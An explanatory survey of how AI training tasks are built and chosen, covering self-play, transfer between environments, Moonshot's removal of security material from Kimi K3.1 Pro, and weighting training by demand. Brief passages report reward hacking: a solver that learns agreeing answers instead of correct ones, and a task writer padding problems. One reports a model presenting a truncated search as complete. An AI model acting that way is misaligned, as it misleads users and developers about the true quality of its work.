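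Very small models can improve much further when the difficulty rises gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 million weights on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. The model then answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and moved on to the next length. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody checked its answers along the way.

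Each step was small enough for the model to get nearly all the new sums right. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 steps, so if each one kept only 99% of the previous accuracy, the model would end at $0.99^{84}\approx43\%$. On multiplication and maze solving, errors did build up this way until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length or majority vote. They also chose how quickly the problems got harder, and training failed when the difficulty rose too fast. Long addition repeats one simple procedure, so the result is weak evidence about work in which harder tasks need different skills.

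### Models that write their own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. To create a puzzle about predicting an output, for example, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to find the correct output. If a share $\bar s$ of the solver's attempts succeed, the reward for writing the puzzle is

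$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar s=0 \text{ or } \bar s=1,\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, the highest reward is 0.875, for a puzzle that the solver gets right exactly once. As the solver improves, the reward for a given puzzle falls, so the model has to write harder ones.

Two models with 7 billion weights improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code. Among models that already specialised in code, larger ones gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These gains are in ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether the models learned new methods.

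R-Zero (2025) also trains a model to challenge itself. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems and another, the Solver, answers them, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The method checks answers using signals from the model, such as agreement between attempts, instead of running a program. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that this kind of training often collapses after early gains, and attributes this partly to questions that look varied but use the same skill. For instance, a problem about two trains meeting can return as one about two boats.

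*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested whether the reward or the choice of tasks causes such collapses. A model wrote short Python programs and predicted their outputs. In some runs, a filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When predicting, the model was rewarded either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language whose programs never have ambiguous outputs.

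| Filter on tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the Python training set, so even the true-output reward became useless. The agreement reward failed in both languages because the solver learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the faulty programs through, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy still looked normal, so a developer watching only test scores would have missed this warning.

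Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable. That held in their runs, but Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on human-written mathematics problems with definite answers. Good tasks may therefore only delay the collapse when agreement is the reward.

The most sustained improvement came from a system with more outside help. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one. A third copy, the guide, scored the new statement for relevance and clarity. The final model, with 7 billion weights, proved more of the original statements than a 671-billion-weight model did in four attempts at each.

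This also bears on the dispute over new abilities. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never solved 1,346 of the statements in four million attempts across the whole set. With the easier statements as practice, it solved almost 10% of those 1,346, though over eight million attempts. Suitable intermediate tasks can evidently help a model solve some problems that it doesn't solve through direct practice.

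### What enters from outside

None of these systems improves using only its own output. Even R-Zero starts from a model trained on human writing. The table shows what each system receives after that initial training. It includes *Dr. Zero* (2026), in which a model writes questions for a search agent and the search results supply facts that the model may not know.

| System | Source of tasks | Check on answers | Other outside information |
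|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | People | Agreement between attempts | Some known answers to decide when to stop |
| Lee and colleagues | A program | None, or filters that need no correct answers | Two million correct examples and a schedule of difficulty |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model | Python | None |
| R-Zero | The model | The model's own signals | None |
| *Dr. Zero* | The model | Answers the model wrote with its questions | Documents from a search engine |
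| Bailey and colleagues | Existing problems, and easier ones from the model | Lean | Another model's examples of how to score tasks |

The outside information limits what each system can learn. Running a program in Python can correct a model's mistake about what the program does, but it can't show that a tax rule changed last month. A search engine could, if the model enters the right query and finds a reliable page. Only feedback from people would show that a customer finds the model's emails too formal. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-training keeps working only while each round gives the solver more learnable information.

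### Why self-written tasks drift from what users want

The reward for writing a puzzle in *Absolute Zero* depends only on how often the solver succeeds, not on user demand, $q(x)$. A question about the output of a pointless program gets the same reward as one about a bug that thousands of programmers encounter, if the solver succeeds equally often on both.

The model can therefore raise its reward by making tasks difficult in ways that don't matter to anyone. Without the guide, Bailey and colleagues' problem writer gradually turned to long statements that joined many claims with "or". Such statements came to make up over 80% of the generated problems, compared with under 10% of the original ones. They gave the solver more problems to practise on, but it proved fewer of the original problems.

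The target problems mattered even more. Without unsolved statements to work towards or a score from the guide, the writer produced many problems of suitable difficulty, but training on them gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can't assume that practice on self-written puzzles will help with expense reports when practice on self-written theorems can fail to help even with other theorems.

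The available checks further narrow the range of tasks, as they do when people write the tasks. The model's habits may also make the tasks less varied. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, long conversations between copies of a model tend to end up in the same few patterns, whatever the original topic.

One way to keep self-written tasks useful, suggested by Bailey and colleagues' method, is to start from requests that the model fails. If the model can't reconcile a company's bank statements with its accounts, it could write a version with ten transactions and one discrepancy, then gradually add more. The developer would still need a grader, and a guide that can identify which simplifications preserve the difficulty users care about. A ten-line statement whose descriptions all match the accounts might teach the model nothing about the abbreviations and missing references that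 made the original request hard.

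## How training tasks shape what a model does well

A model that has practised reconciling ten-line bank statements may do better on real ones, and perhaps on stock records too. It may also get worse at something unrelated. Researchers use the word transfer for a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. If $s_0(k)$ is a model's success rate on tasks of type $k$ before training, and $s_j(k)$ its rate after training on type $j$, the transfer from $j$ to $k$ is

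$$T_{j\to k}=s_j(k)-s_0(k),$$

and the average for users changes by

$$\Delta J_q=\sum_k q(k)\,T_{j\to k}.$$

A small loss on common requests can cancel a large gain on rare ones. Suppose practice on spreadsheets raises a model's success rate by 20 points on spreadsheets and 5 on databases, but lowers it by 3 on letters. If spreadsheets and databases each make up 10% of requests and letters make up 80%, the average success rate across users' requests rises by only $2+0.5-2.4=0.1$ points.

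### New examples, new tools and new work

Suppose a model practises issuing refunds in one shop's computer system. The easiest test uses new customers in the same system. A harder test uses another shop's system, where the work is the same but the tools and rules differ. The hardest uses different work, such as planning a trip. A developer who reports that training "generalises" could mean that the model does well on any of these tests. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, treat Amazon and eBay as part of the same domain, but shopping and mathematics as separate domains.

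Planning, checking results and reading error messages are useful in almost every task, so these skills are the most likely to carry over to new tasks. Knowledge of one field is often not useful in another. For example, knowing a shop's 30-day refund rule doesn't help a model answer questions about an airline's baggage allowance.

Models can carry habits from training into tasks where those habits cause mistakes. Mehta and colleagues built Corecraft, a simulated seller of computer parts in which a search returns at most ten results. When they asked GPT-5.2 for all of November's orders for a product, its search returned exactly ten, the earliest from 18 November, and it reported them as the complete list. If a model practises only in systems where every search is complete, its training doesn't teach it to look for more results.

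### Gains outside the training environment

After training GLM 4.6 on their 1,000 Corecraft tasks, Mehta and colleagues tested it at all three distances from those tasks.

| Test | Relation to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 unseen Corecraft tasks | New examples | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service with different tools | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
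| Toolathlon | Mostly different work | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon has 108 tasks, such as grading coursework and managing servers, across 32 applications. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The number of turns it took per task also rose, from 27.9 to 33.2, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

All six authors work for Surge AI, which benefits if customers believe the environments it sells teach general skills. Mehta and colleagues credit Corecraft's quality, variety and realism. But they trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler or less realistic version, so the experiment can't show which of these properties mattered or whether any practice with tools would have worked as well.

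A second experiment, reported in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used environments written by GPT-5 instead of people. The pipeline, called Agent World Model, produced 1,000 small applications for shopping, travel, finance and other everyday purposes, each with a database and an average of 35 tools. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 3,315 tasks in 526 of these environments, then tested the models on three benchmarks that the tasks were not designed for.

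| Model | Function calls (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real online tools (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8 billion weights | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14 billion weights | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, although the smallest rise is too small to mean much. The gains came mainly from easier problems. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-weight model improved by 26.7 points on problems that need few function calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. The training may therefore have taught the model more about handling tools correctly than about working through long problems.

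The reward penalised any reply that was not a properly formatted tool call, and no training task required a refusal. On tests of whether a model avoids inventing unsuitable calls, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward had taught it to use a tool whether or not one was needed. The other two models' scores hardly changed.

Training on one kind of task can improve a model's performance on tasks about unrelated subjects. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into about 13,000 training environments. In one, the model has to find the number closest to a target in a hidden sorted list by looking up one position at a time. After this training, Qwen2.5-32B's average score on six tests outside the training environments rose from 42.3% to 49.6%. Its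 success rate on simulated household chores rose from 66.8% to 80.8%, although it had not trained on any chores.

To find out why, Du and colleagues read the models' attempts. When asked to heat a tomato and throw it away, both the original and the trained model went to the fridge, but only the trained model wrote out a plan first: find the tomato, pick it up, use the microwave, then find the bin. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that planning carried over. QwQ-32B, a different model that already specialised in long reasoning, improved at using tools but lost 3.3 points on logic puzzles.

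The training method also affected transfer. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 10,000 correct solutions derived from the original programs, its success rate on new CodeGym tasks rose from 30.1% to 65.6%, but its average outside CodeGym fell slightly, to 41.3%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the outside average to 47.9%, much closer to the result of reinforcement learning. Evidently, the way the solutions were written mattered as well as the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

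### Losses outside the training environment

Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), laboratory experiments (SciWorld), and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They used two starting versions of the model. One had practised briefly in the shop, and the other had learned from examples covering every environment except Sokoban. Of the 18 scores they report for the other environments, 16 were lower after training. The table shows the results for the second version, in percentage points.

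| Training environment | Characters in each observation | Average steps per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Losses tended to be smaller after training in environments that gave the model more to read at each step and required more planning. Liu and colleagues measured reading in characters and planning by the number of steps a task took, counting failures as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban were fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needed less planning and ALFWorld gave the model less to read. Realism didn't predict transfer. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less damage than training on ALFWorld's realistic household chores.

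With only four environments, many other differences could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". For example, a model might lose more elsewhere simply because it learned more in the environment it trained on. To test this, they trained twice as long on Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points and the average loss elsewhere to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. Longer training increased the loss, but it doesn't explain all of the difference between environments.

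They also changed one of the properties directly. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, without changing the task or its solution. The combined score in unseen environments improved in all six comparisons. For the second version of the model trained in WebShop, the average drop in score shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Learning to pick out what matters from a cluttered screen seems to carry over to new environments, and a developer can add clutter with very little effort.

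Another experiment shows how a model can learn habits that suit only one environment. When Liu and colleagues stopped the first version from writing out its reasoning, its success rate on the household chores it had practised rose from 73% to 77%, but its success rate in the shop fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. Without written reasoning, it may have learned which command usually comes next in a simulated house, which doesn't help it choose a product.

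### How many environments are enough

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 179 environments, each a visual puzzle or game. For each of six categories, the researchers trained a model on all but two of the category's environments, then tested it on the held-out environments from all six. Training on one category raised the score on another in 25 of 30 cases. Training on geometry accounted for three of the five declines, including the largest, a drop from 7.5 to 4.1 on planning puzzles.

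Meng and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow set of tasks teaches a model a default strategy that fails on other tasks. Many geometry tasks ask for one number, such as the area of a shape, so a model can learn to estimate it straight from the picture. Estimating fails on a puzzle that has to be solved move by move. Training on crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole lowered the score on 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles. The researchers think the cautious, local moves that work on the lake don't suit 2048, where every move rearranges the board. They didn't test either explanation directly.

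They rank the categories by adding up the improvements each produced, which puts "cognition" (visual patterns and mental rotation) first. That total includes each category's effect on its own tests, and cognition falls to fifth when this effect is excluded. The top three are then the categories with 19 to 21 training environments, and the bottom two are cognition with eight and geometry with six. This second ranking is a little unfair to cognition, because its tests improved the most, on average, after practice on other categories. Still, the number of environments may explain the ranking as much as their content does.

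The number of training environments may also help explain why the studies disagree. Practice in a single online shop lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' second version on household chores from 21.9% to 17.0%. Practice in CodeGym's thousands of environments raised a Qwen model of similar size from 43.6% to 51.3% on the same kind of chores. The models and training differed in many other ways, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single model. Training in 10 of their synthetic environments severely reduced its scores, training in 100 improved them, and training in 526 improved them further. Each environment had roughly ten tasks, so the smallest run also had far fewer tasks, and the drop could have come from having too few environments or too few tasks.

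Corecraft is an exception because training in that one environment improved results elsewhere. Its tasks range from simple look-ups to repairs that combine product data, warranty terms and promotions. GLM 4.6, the model trained there, is also over 40 times the size of Liu and colleagues' model and saw each task in only one round of training. A large model trained briefly may have less chance to pick up narrow habits, but nobody has tested this by training both models in both settings.

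### Leaving a skill out: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers usually add tasks to improve a skill, but in October 2026 Moonshot removed tasks to limit one in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its K3 model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's ability to break into software rose steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general data used between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Because anyone would be able to download the finished model, Moonshot removed the security content from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

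Moonshot then used an in-house test to compare versions trained with and without the material. The model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw to run its own code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version, trained without the material, solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

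The omission doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the full version had gained over K3. Finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as following data through a large program and working out why it crashes. A model that practises these skills to fix bugs can use them to exploit bugs too.

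The comparison between the two new versions is unusually useful because large developers rarely publish the effects of leaving training material out. However, Moonshot removed material from both stages, so the comparison can't show how much each stage contributed. The filter may also have missed some security material, in which case the 9.5-point difference understates how much security material contributes.

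The comparison with K3 is much less useful for isolating a cause. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and that Moonshot gives no breakdown of the data or computing. The 47.7-point difference could come from practice on ordinary code, practice on other long tasks, or better use of K3's existing knowledge. Whatever the cause, removing the obvious training material was not enough to prevent the skill, which matters to developers who want a model to lack a dangerous one.

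### Why ability is uneven

A model may reliably correct a faulty budget but often fail to correct a faulty staff rota, even though a person who can do one can usually do the other. In Gym-V, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a puzzle about placing chess queens fell from the easiest of three levels to the hardest, where it was 77% of its easiest-level value. On a puzzle about paths through a grid, the equivalent figure was 13%. Meng and colleagues didn't test people on these puzzles, so the difference in difficulty between levels may also vary from one puzzle to the other for people.

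Training coverage is an obvious explanation for such gaps, but the Corecraft results are limited evidence for it. After its Corecraft training, GLM 4.6 solved 38% of Toolathlon's data analysis and finance tasks but only 13% of those about monitoring systems and 8% of those in the note-taking program Notion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that some abilities may need environments of their own. However, the last two categories contain only five and four tasks, and the paper gives no category scores from before the training, so the model may already have had the same weaknesses. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence that coverage matters, and it showed a moderate effect.

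Gaps can also come from earlier stages of training. K3 scored much lower than leading American models on hacking tests, despite strong general results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of that skill. This conjecture rests partly on an accusation by an American official. Refusals are a less likely cause, because NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks in government tests. But missing examples can't be the whole reason if K3.1 Pro could reach 81% on Moonshot's test after the company had removed its security material.

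Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved almost none of the laboratory tasks in SciWorld. Extensive reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were hardly any successes to reinforce. The model improved only after it learned from expert examples. A list of its reinforcement learning tasks would have included SciWorld, even though reinforcement learning alone hadn't made the model better at it.

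Grading quality can produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model on the same environments with three different graders, starting from a BFCLv3 score of 53.8. The score rose to 55.5 when a language model graded from the attempt alone, to 60.0 when code checked the database, and to 65.9 when a language model graded from both the attempt and the results of the code checks. A model can therefore have plenty of practice tasks in a subject and still improve little at it if the grader is poor. For example, a model could become better at budgets than at rotas if a program can check a budget's totals but nobody has written down what makes a rota fair.

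Sometimes the model lacks information that a person would have. In one Gym-V puzzle, the model had to find the longest path in a picture. It made little progress from the picture alone but quickly reached a nearly perfect score when given a caption describing it. In Sokoban, training mostly failed unless the prompt included the rules. Minesweeper was an exception, as the model did better without them. An employee who corrects a rota knows that two colleagues share a car and that Fridays are busy. A model that sees only the spreadsheet may fail because it doesn't have those facts, and more practice on rotas would not supply them.

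A developer can often tell these causes apart with a few simple experiments. If the model succeeds once the missing facts are added to the request, the problem was context. If it still fails, the developer can run many attempts and have a person check them. Occasional successes that the grader also marks as correct suggest that more practice would help. If the grader rejects good attempts or accepts bad ones, it needs fixing before more training. If the model never succeeds, it may need examples or easier tasks before reinforcement learning can help.

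### Tasks for every occupation, or enough variety

A developer of a general assistant could try to build training tasks for every occupation, or build a varied set and rely on general skill to cover the other occupations. The decision is expensive, and the evidence on transfer can inform it.

The case for training on tasks from every occupation is that much of the skill in a job is specific to it. A pharmacist knows which drugs interact, and a customs agent knows which form a shipment needs. Planning and careful checking don't replace this knowledge, and a model that lacks it may confidently apply the rules of a job it has practised. Liu and colleagues found that practising some jobs can make a model worse at the ones left out.

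The largest companies may be able to afford this. If a developer wanted 100 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, the 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million at the prices Barber and Denain mostly heard. Computing would add another $240 million, by Mechanize's estimate. The total is less than half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. Finding experts and writing reliable graders for 1,000 occupations would probably be harder than paying for them.

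The opposing argument is that most jobs combine a limited number of activities, such as finding a record, comparing it with a rule, changing something and telling someone about it. A model that has done these in hundreds of different systems should be able to handle a new one, and it can look up the rules it doesn't know. Agent World Model and CodeGym support this, since both improved performance on work that their training tasks did not copy. Occupations also change, and many requests to an assistant belong to no occupation, so even a complete list of jobs would leave gaps.

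The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the benefit of practising a task a model can get from practising other tasks. Gym-V allows a direct, small-scale comparison. For each category or game, the table shows how much the score rose after training on it, and the largest rise after training on a different one.

| Test | Practice on the same kind | Best result from another kind |
|---|---|---|
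| Cognition | +16.7 | +15.5 |
| Logic | +9.0 | +9.9 |
| Planning puzzles | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | +6.6 | +3.2 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| FrozenLake (game) | +97.4 | +45.0 |
| Minesweeper (game) | +41.3 | +6.5 |
| Sokoban (game) | +26.3 | +9.6 |
| 2048 (game) | +6.0 | +1.0 |

On the six kinds of puzzle, which the model answers in one turn, practice on other tasks sometimes worked as well as direct practice, or better. In all four games, which take many moves, direct practice was at least twice as good. The right-hand column overstates transfer because it shows the best of several results, chosen after the fact. In the games, each model had also practised only one other game. Still, the difference fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their varied training helped much less on problems with many steps.

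If the same holds for office work, training on varied tasks may be enough for short requests in an unfamiliar field, while long procedures such as closing a company's accounts need tasks of their own. A developer could test this by leaving a few occupations out of training and gradually adding more of the others. If scores on the omitted occupations keep rising towards the level that direct training achieves, the developer doesn't need tasks for every occupation, but if they level off far below it, the omitted occupations are the ones to build tasks for next.

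## Dividing training among many applications

The simplest way to divide training is to match usage, so that if half of users' requests concern coding, half of the training does too. This is a sensible starting point, but a model may already do the most common work well and gain little from more practice. Kinds of work also differ in how many resources practice takes, how much that practice helps with other work, how much users value a success, and how much harm a failure does.

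### Correcting a mismatch with demand

Suppose a developer wants to train in the users' proportions, $q(x)$, but the available tasks come in other proportions, $p(x)$. Multiplying each task's contribution by $q(x)/p(x)$ makes the training average equal to the users' average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,s_\pi(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,s_\pi(x)=J_q(\pi).$$

If writing makes up 5% of training and 25% of use, each writing attempt gets a weight of 5. If coding makes up 60% of training and 20% of use, each coding attempt gets a weight of 1/3. Filtering tasks by difficulty changes the training shares $p$, so the developer should calculate the weights after filtering.

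Large weights make the updates noisy. Suppose customer service makes up 20% of use but only 1% of training, so each customer-service task gets a weight of 20. A batch of 100 tasks contains one customer-service task on average, but 37% of batches contain none and 26% contain at least two. Customer service therefore has no influence on some updates and far too much on others. The weight also multiplies the effect of any mistake in grading a customer-service task by 20.

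If rewards vary about equally within each kind of work, $n$ weighted attempts give about as precise an estimate of the users' average as

$$\frac{n}{\sum_k q(k)^2/p(k)}$$

attempts drawn in the users' proportions. Take an assistant with training shares of 60% coding, 20% search, 10% office work, 5% writing and 5% customer service, whose users want 20%, 20%, 25%, 25% and 10%. The sum is 2.34, so 1,000 weighted attempts are worth about 430.

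Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves part of the mismatch. With a cap of 2, customer service in the earlier example would receive about 2% of the total weight instead of 20%. Drawing customer-service tasks more often works better if there are enough of them. If the developer has only ten, the model will practise the same ten repeatedly and may memorise them.

Weighting cannot help with a kind of task that training never draws. Its $p(x)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and there are no attempts to weight. The developer has to build such tasks or rely on transfer from training on other tasks.

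### Choosing what to train on next

In the next example, demand is 50% coding, 30% spreadsheets and 20% customer service. A unit of training is a fixed number of attempts. For each kind of work, the table shows how many percentage points one unit of training on it adds to the success rates for all three.

| One unit of training on | Coding | Spreadsheets | Customer service | Users' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
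| Coding | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Spreadsheets | 0 | +5 | +1 | +1.7 |
| Customer service | −1 | +1 | +6 | +1.0 |

The last column weights each gain by demand and adds the results. For customer service, the total is $0.5\times(-1)+0.3\times1+0.2\times6=1.0$. Spreadsheets should come first even though coding is the largest use, because the model improves faster at spreadsheets. Training on customer service produces the largest single gain, but few users benefit from it and coding gets slightly worse.

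These gains shrink as training continues. Suppose each further unit of training on the same kind of work adds 70% as much as the one before, and its side effects shrink at the same rate.

| Unit | Coding | Spreadsheets | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.91 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Fifth | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

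After one unit of spreadsheets, coding is the best next choice, because its first unit adds more than a second unit of spreadsheets. A developer with ten units of training should choose the ten largest numbers in the table: four units of spreadsheets, three of coding and three of customer service. This raises the users' average by 9.3 points. Dividing the units in proportion to usage (five for coding, three for spreadsheets and two for customer service) raises it by 9.0. Using all ten units on spreadsheets, the best first choice, raises it by only 5.5.

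The calculation assumes that training on one kind of work doesn't change how much the model can still improve at the others. But if training on coding also makes the model better at spreadsheets, training on spreadsheets may then add less, so a developer would have to measure the gains again during training.

Cost and value can also change the order. If $c_j$ is the cost of a unit of training on $j$, and $v(k)$ is the value of a success at $k$, including the harm that a failure would have done, the developer should compare

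$$\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_k q(k)\,v(k)\,T_{j\to k}.$$

If a unit of coding training costs twice as much as a unit of the others, the first unit of coding adds only 0.65 points for the same money, which is less than customer service adds. If costs are equal but a success at coding is worth three times as much as a success at the others, the first unit adds 3.3 points for coding, 1.7 for spreadsheets and 0 for customer service, because the harm customer service training does to coding now cancels its benefits.

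Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured the values in a table like this for a real model. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each of mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems per copy. The logic problems asked which characters were telling the truth and which were lying. The table shows the gains in percentage points, calculated from scores logged during training.

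| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Suppose 70% of users' requests were for mathematics and 10% for each of the others. Training on logic would raise the average score, weighted by those requests, by 26.3 points, and training on mathematics would raise it by 20.2. Logic training would do better because it improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did and also brought the logic score to nearly perfect.

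Some of this apparent transfer may come from learning how to give an answer. Before training, the model scored only 8% to 11% on the four-option science test, where guessing would score 25%. It must often have failed to produce a usable answer, and practice on almost any subject could fix that. A model that already gave usable answers would probably show much less transfer.

### Training together or in sequence

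Once a developer has chosen the shares, the model can practise all kinds of work in the same run or one kind after another. According to *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), tasks in a mixed run have to share one training process even though their rewards and attempt lengths differ, while separate stages can each use settings that suit the work.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training models on mathematics, science and logic in all six orders and on a mixture of the three. The table shows the final test accuracy for the best and worst orders, the mixture, and three models each trained on one subject.

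| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject per model | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

Training a model on subjects in a poor order can cause it to forget what it learned earlier. When a model trained on science was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science produced a model that scored 40.8% on science and 83.3% on mathematics, both slightly better than training on that subject alone.

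Logic came last in that order, so forgetting can't explain its score of 63.8%. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn. It may have done this by reducing the variety of the model's attempts, leaving fewer useful ones to reinforce, but Yang and colleagues didn't test any explanation.

Mixed training had the highest average, both here and in a second set of runs that replaced logic with puzzles. It beat the best order by only 1.9 points in the first set and 0.6 in the second, so the gap of almost 14 points between the best and worst orders matters more. A developer with three subjects can try all six orders, but five subjects have 120 orders, and mixing avoids the need to find a good one. All of these results come from one small model answering short questions, and agents that work for hours may behave differently.

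Some developers still find it useful to train on applications in sequence. *K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that coding practice worked better for its smaller models when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. For the smallest, with 0.9 billion weights, the team alternated between mathematics and coding, because its usual mathematics training had left the model's output with too little variety. Mathematics scores could improve again after a round of coding.

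### Training specialists and combining them

A third approach is to train a separate copy of the model for each kind of work, then combine the copies. Moonshot switched to this approach between two generations of its models. *Kimi K2* describes a joint reinforcement learning stage, whereas *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training across three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max). Each combination of domain and level had its own specialist copy, nine in all, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Separating the effort levels makes sense because a coding model that should answer quickly needs to behave differently from one that should think for an hour.

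Moonshot combined the nine by distillation, in which a student model learns from teachers. The student makes its own attempt at a task, and the specialist for that domain and effort level acts as the teacher. In a common version of the method, each token $a_t$ that the student writes receives the score

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If the student gives a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Moonshot limits the size of the score so that a few tokens can't dominate an update.

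The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for hundreds of actions. Because it trains on its own attempts, it also learns to handle its own mistakes, which the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as especially important for a model that has to work in every domain.

Other developers use the same method with different numbers of specialists. Beam combines an agentic expert with a second expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. One advantage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, is that each can be trained and tested separately. KAT-Coder-V2.5 has five experts. Its developers chose distillation partly because averaging the experts' weights or fine-tuning on one domain after another often improves one domain at the expense of another. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this a "see-saw effect".

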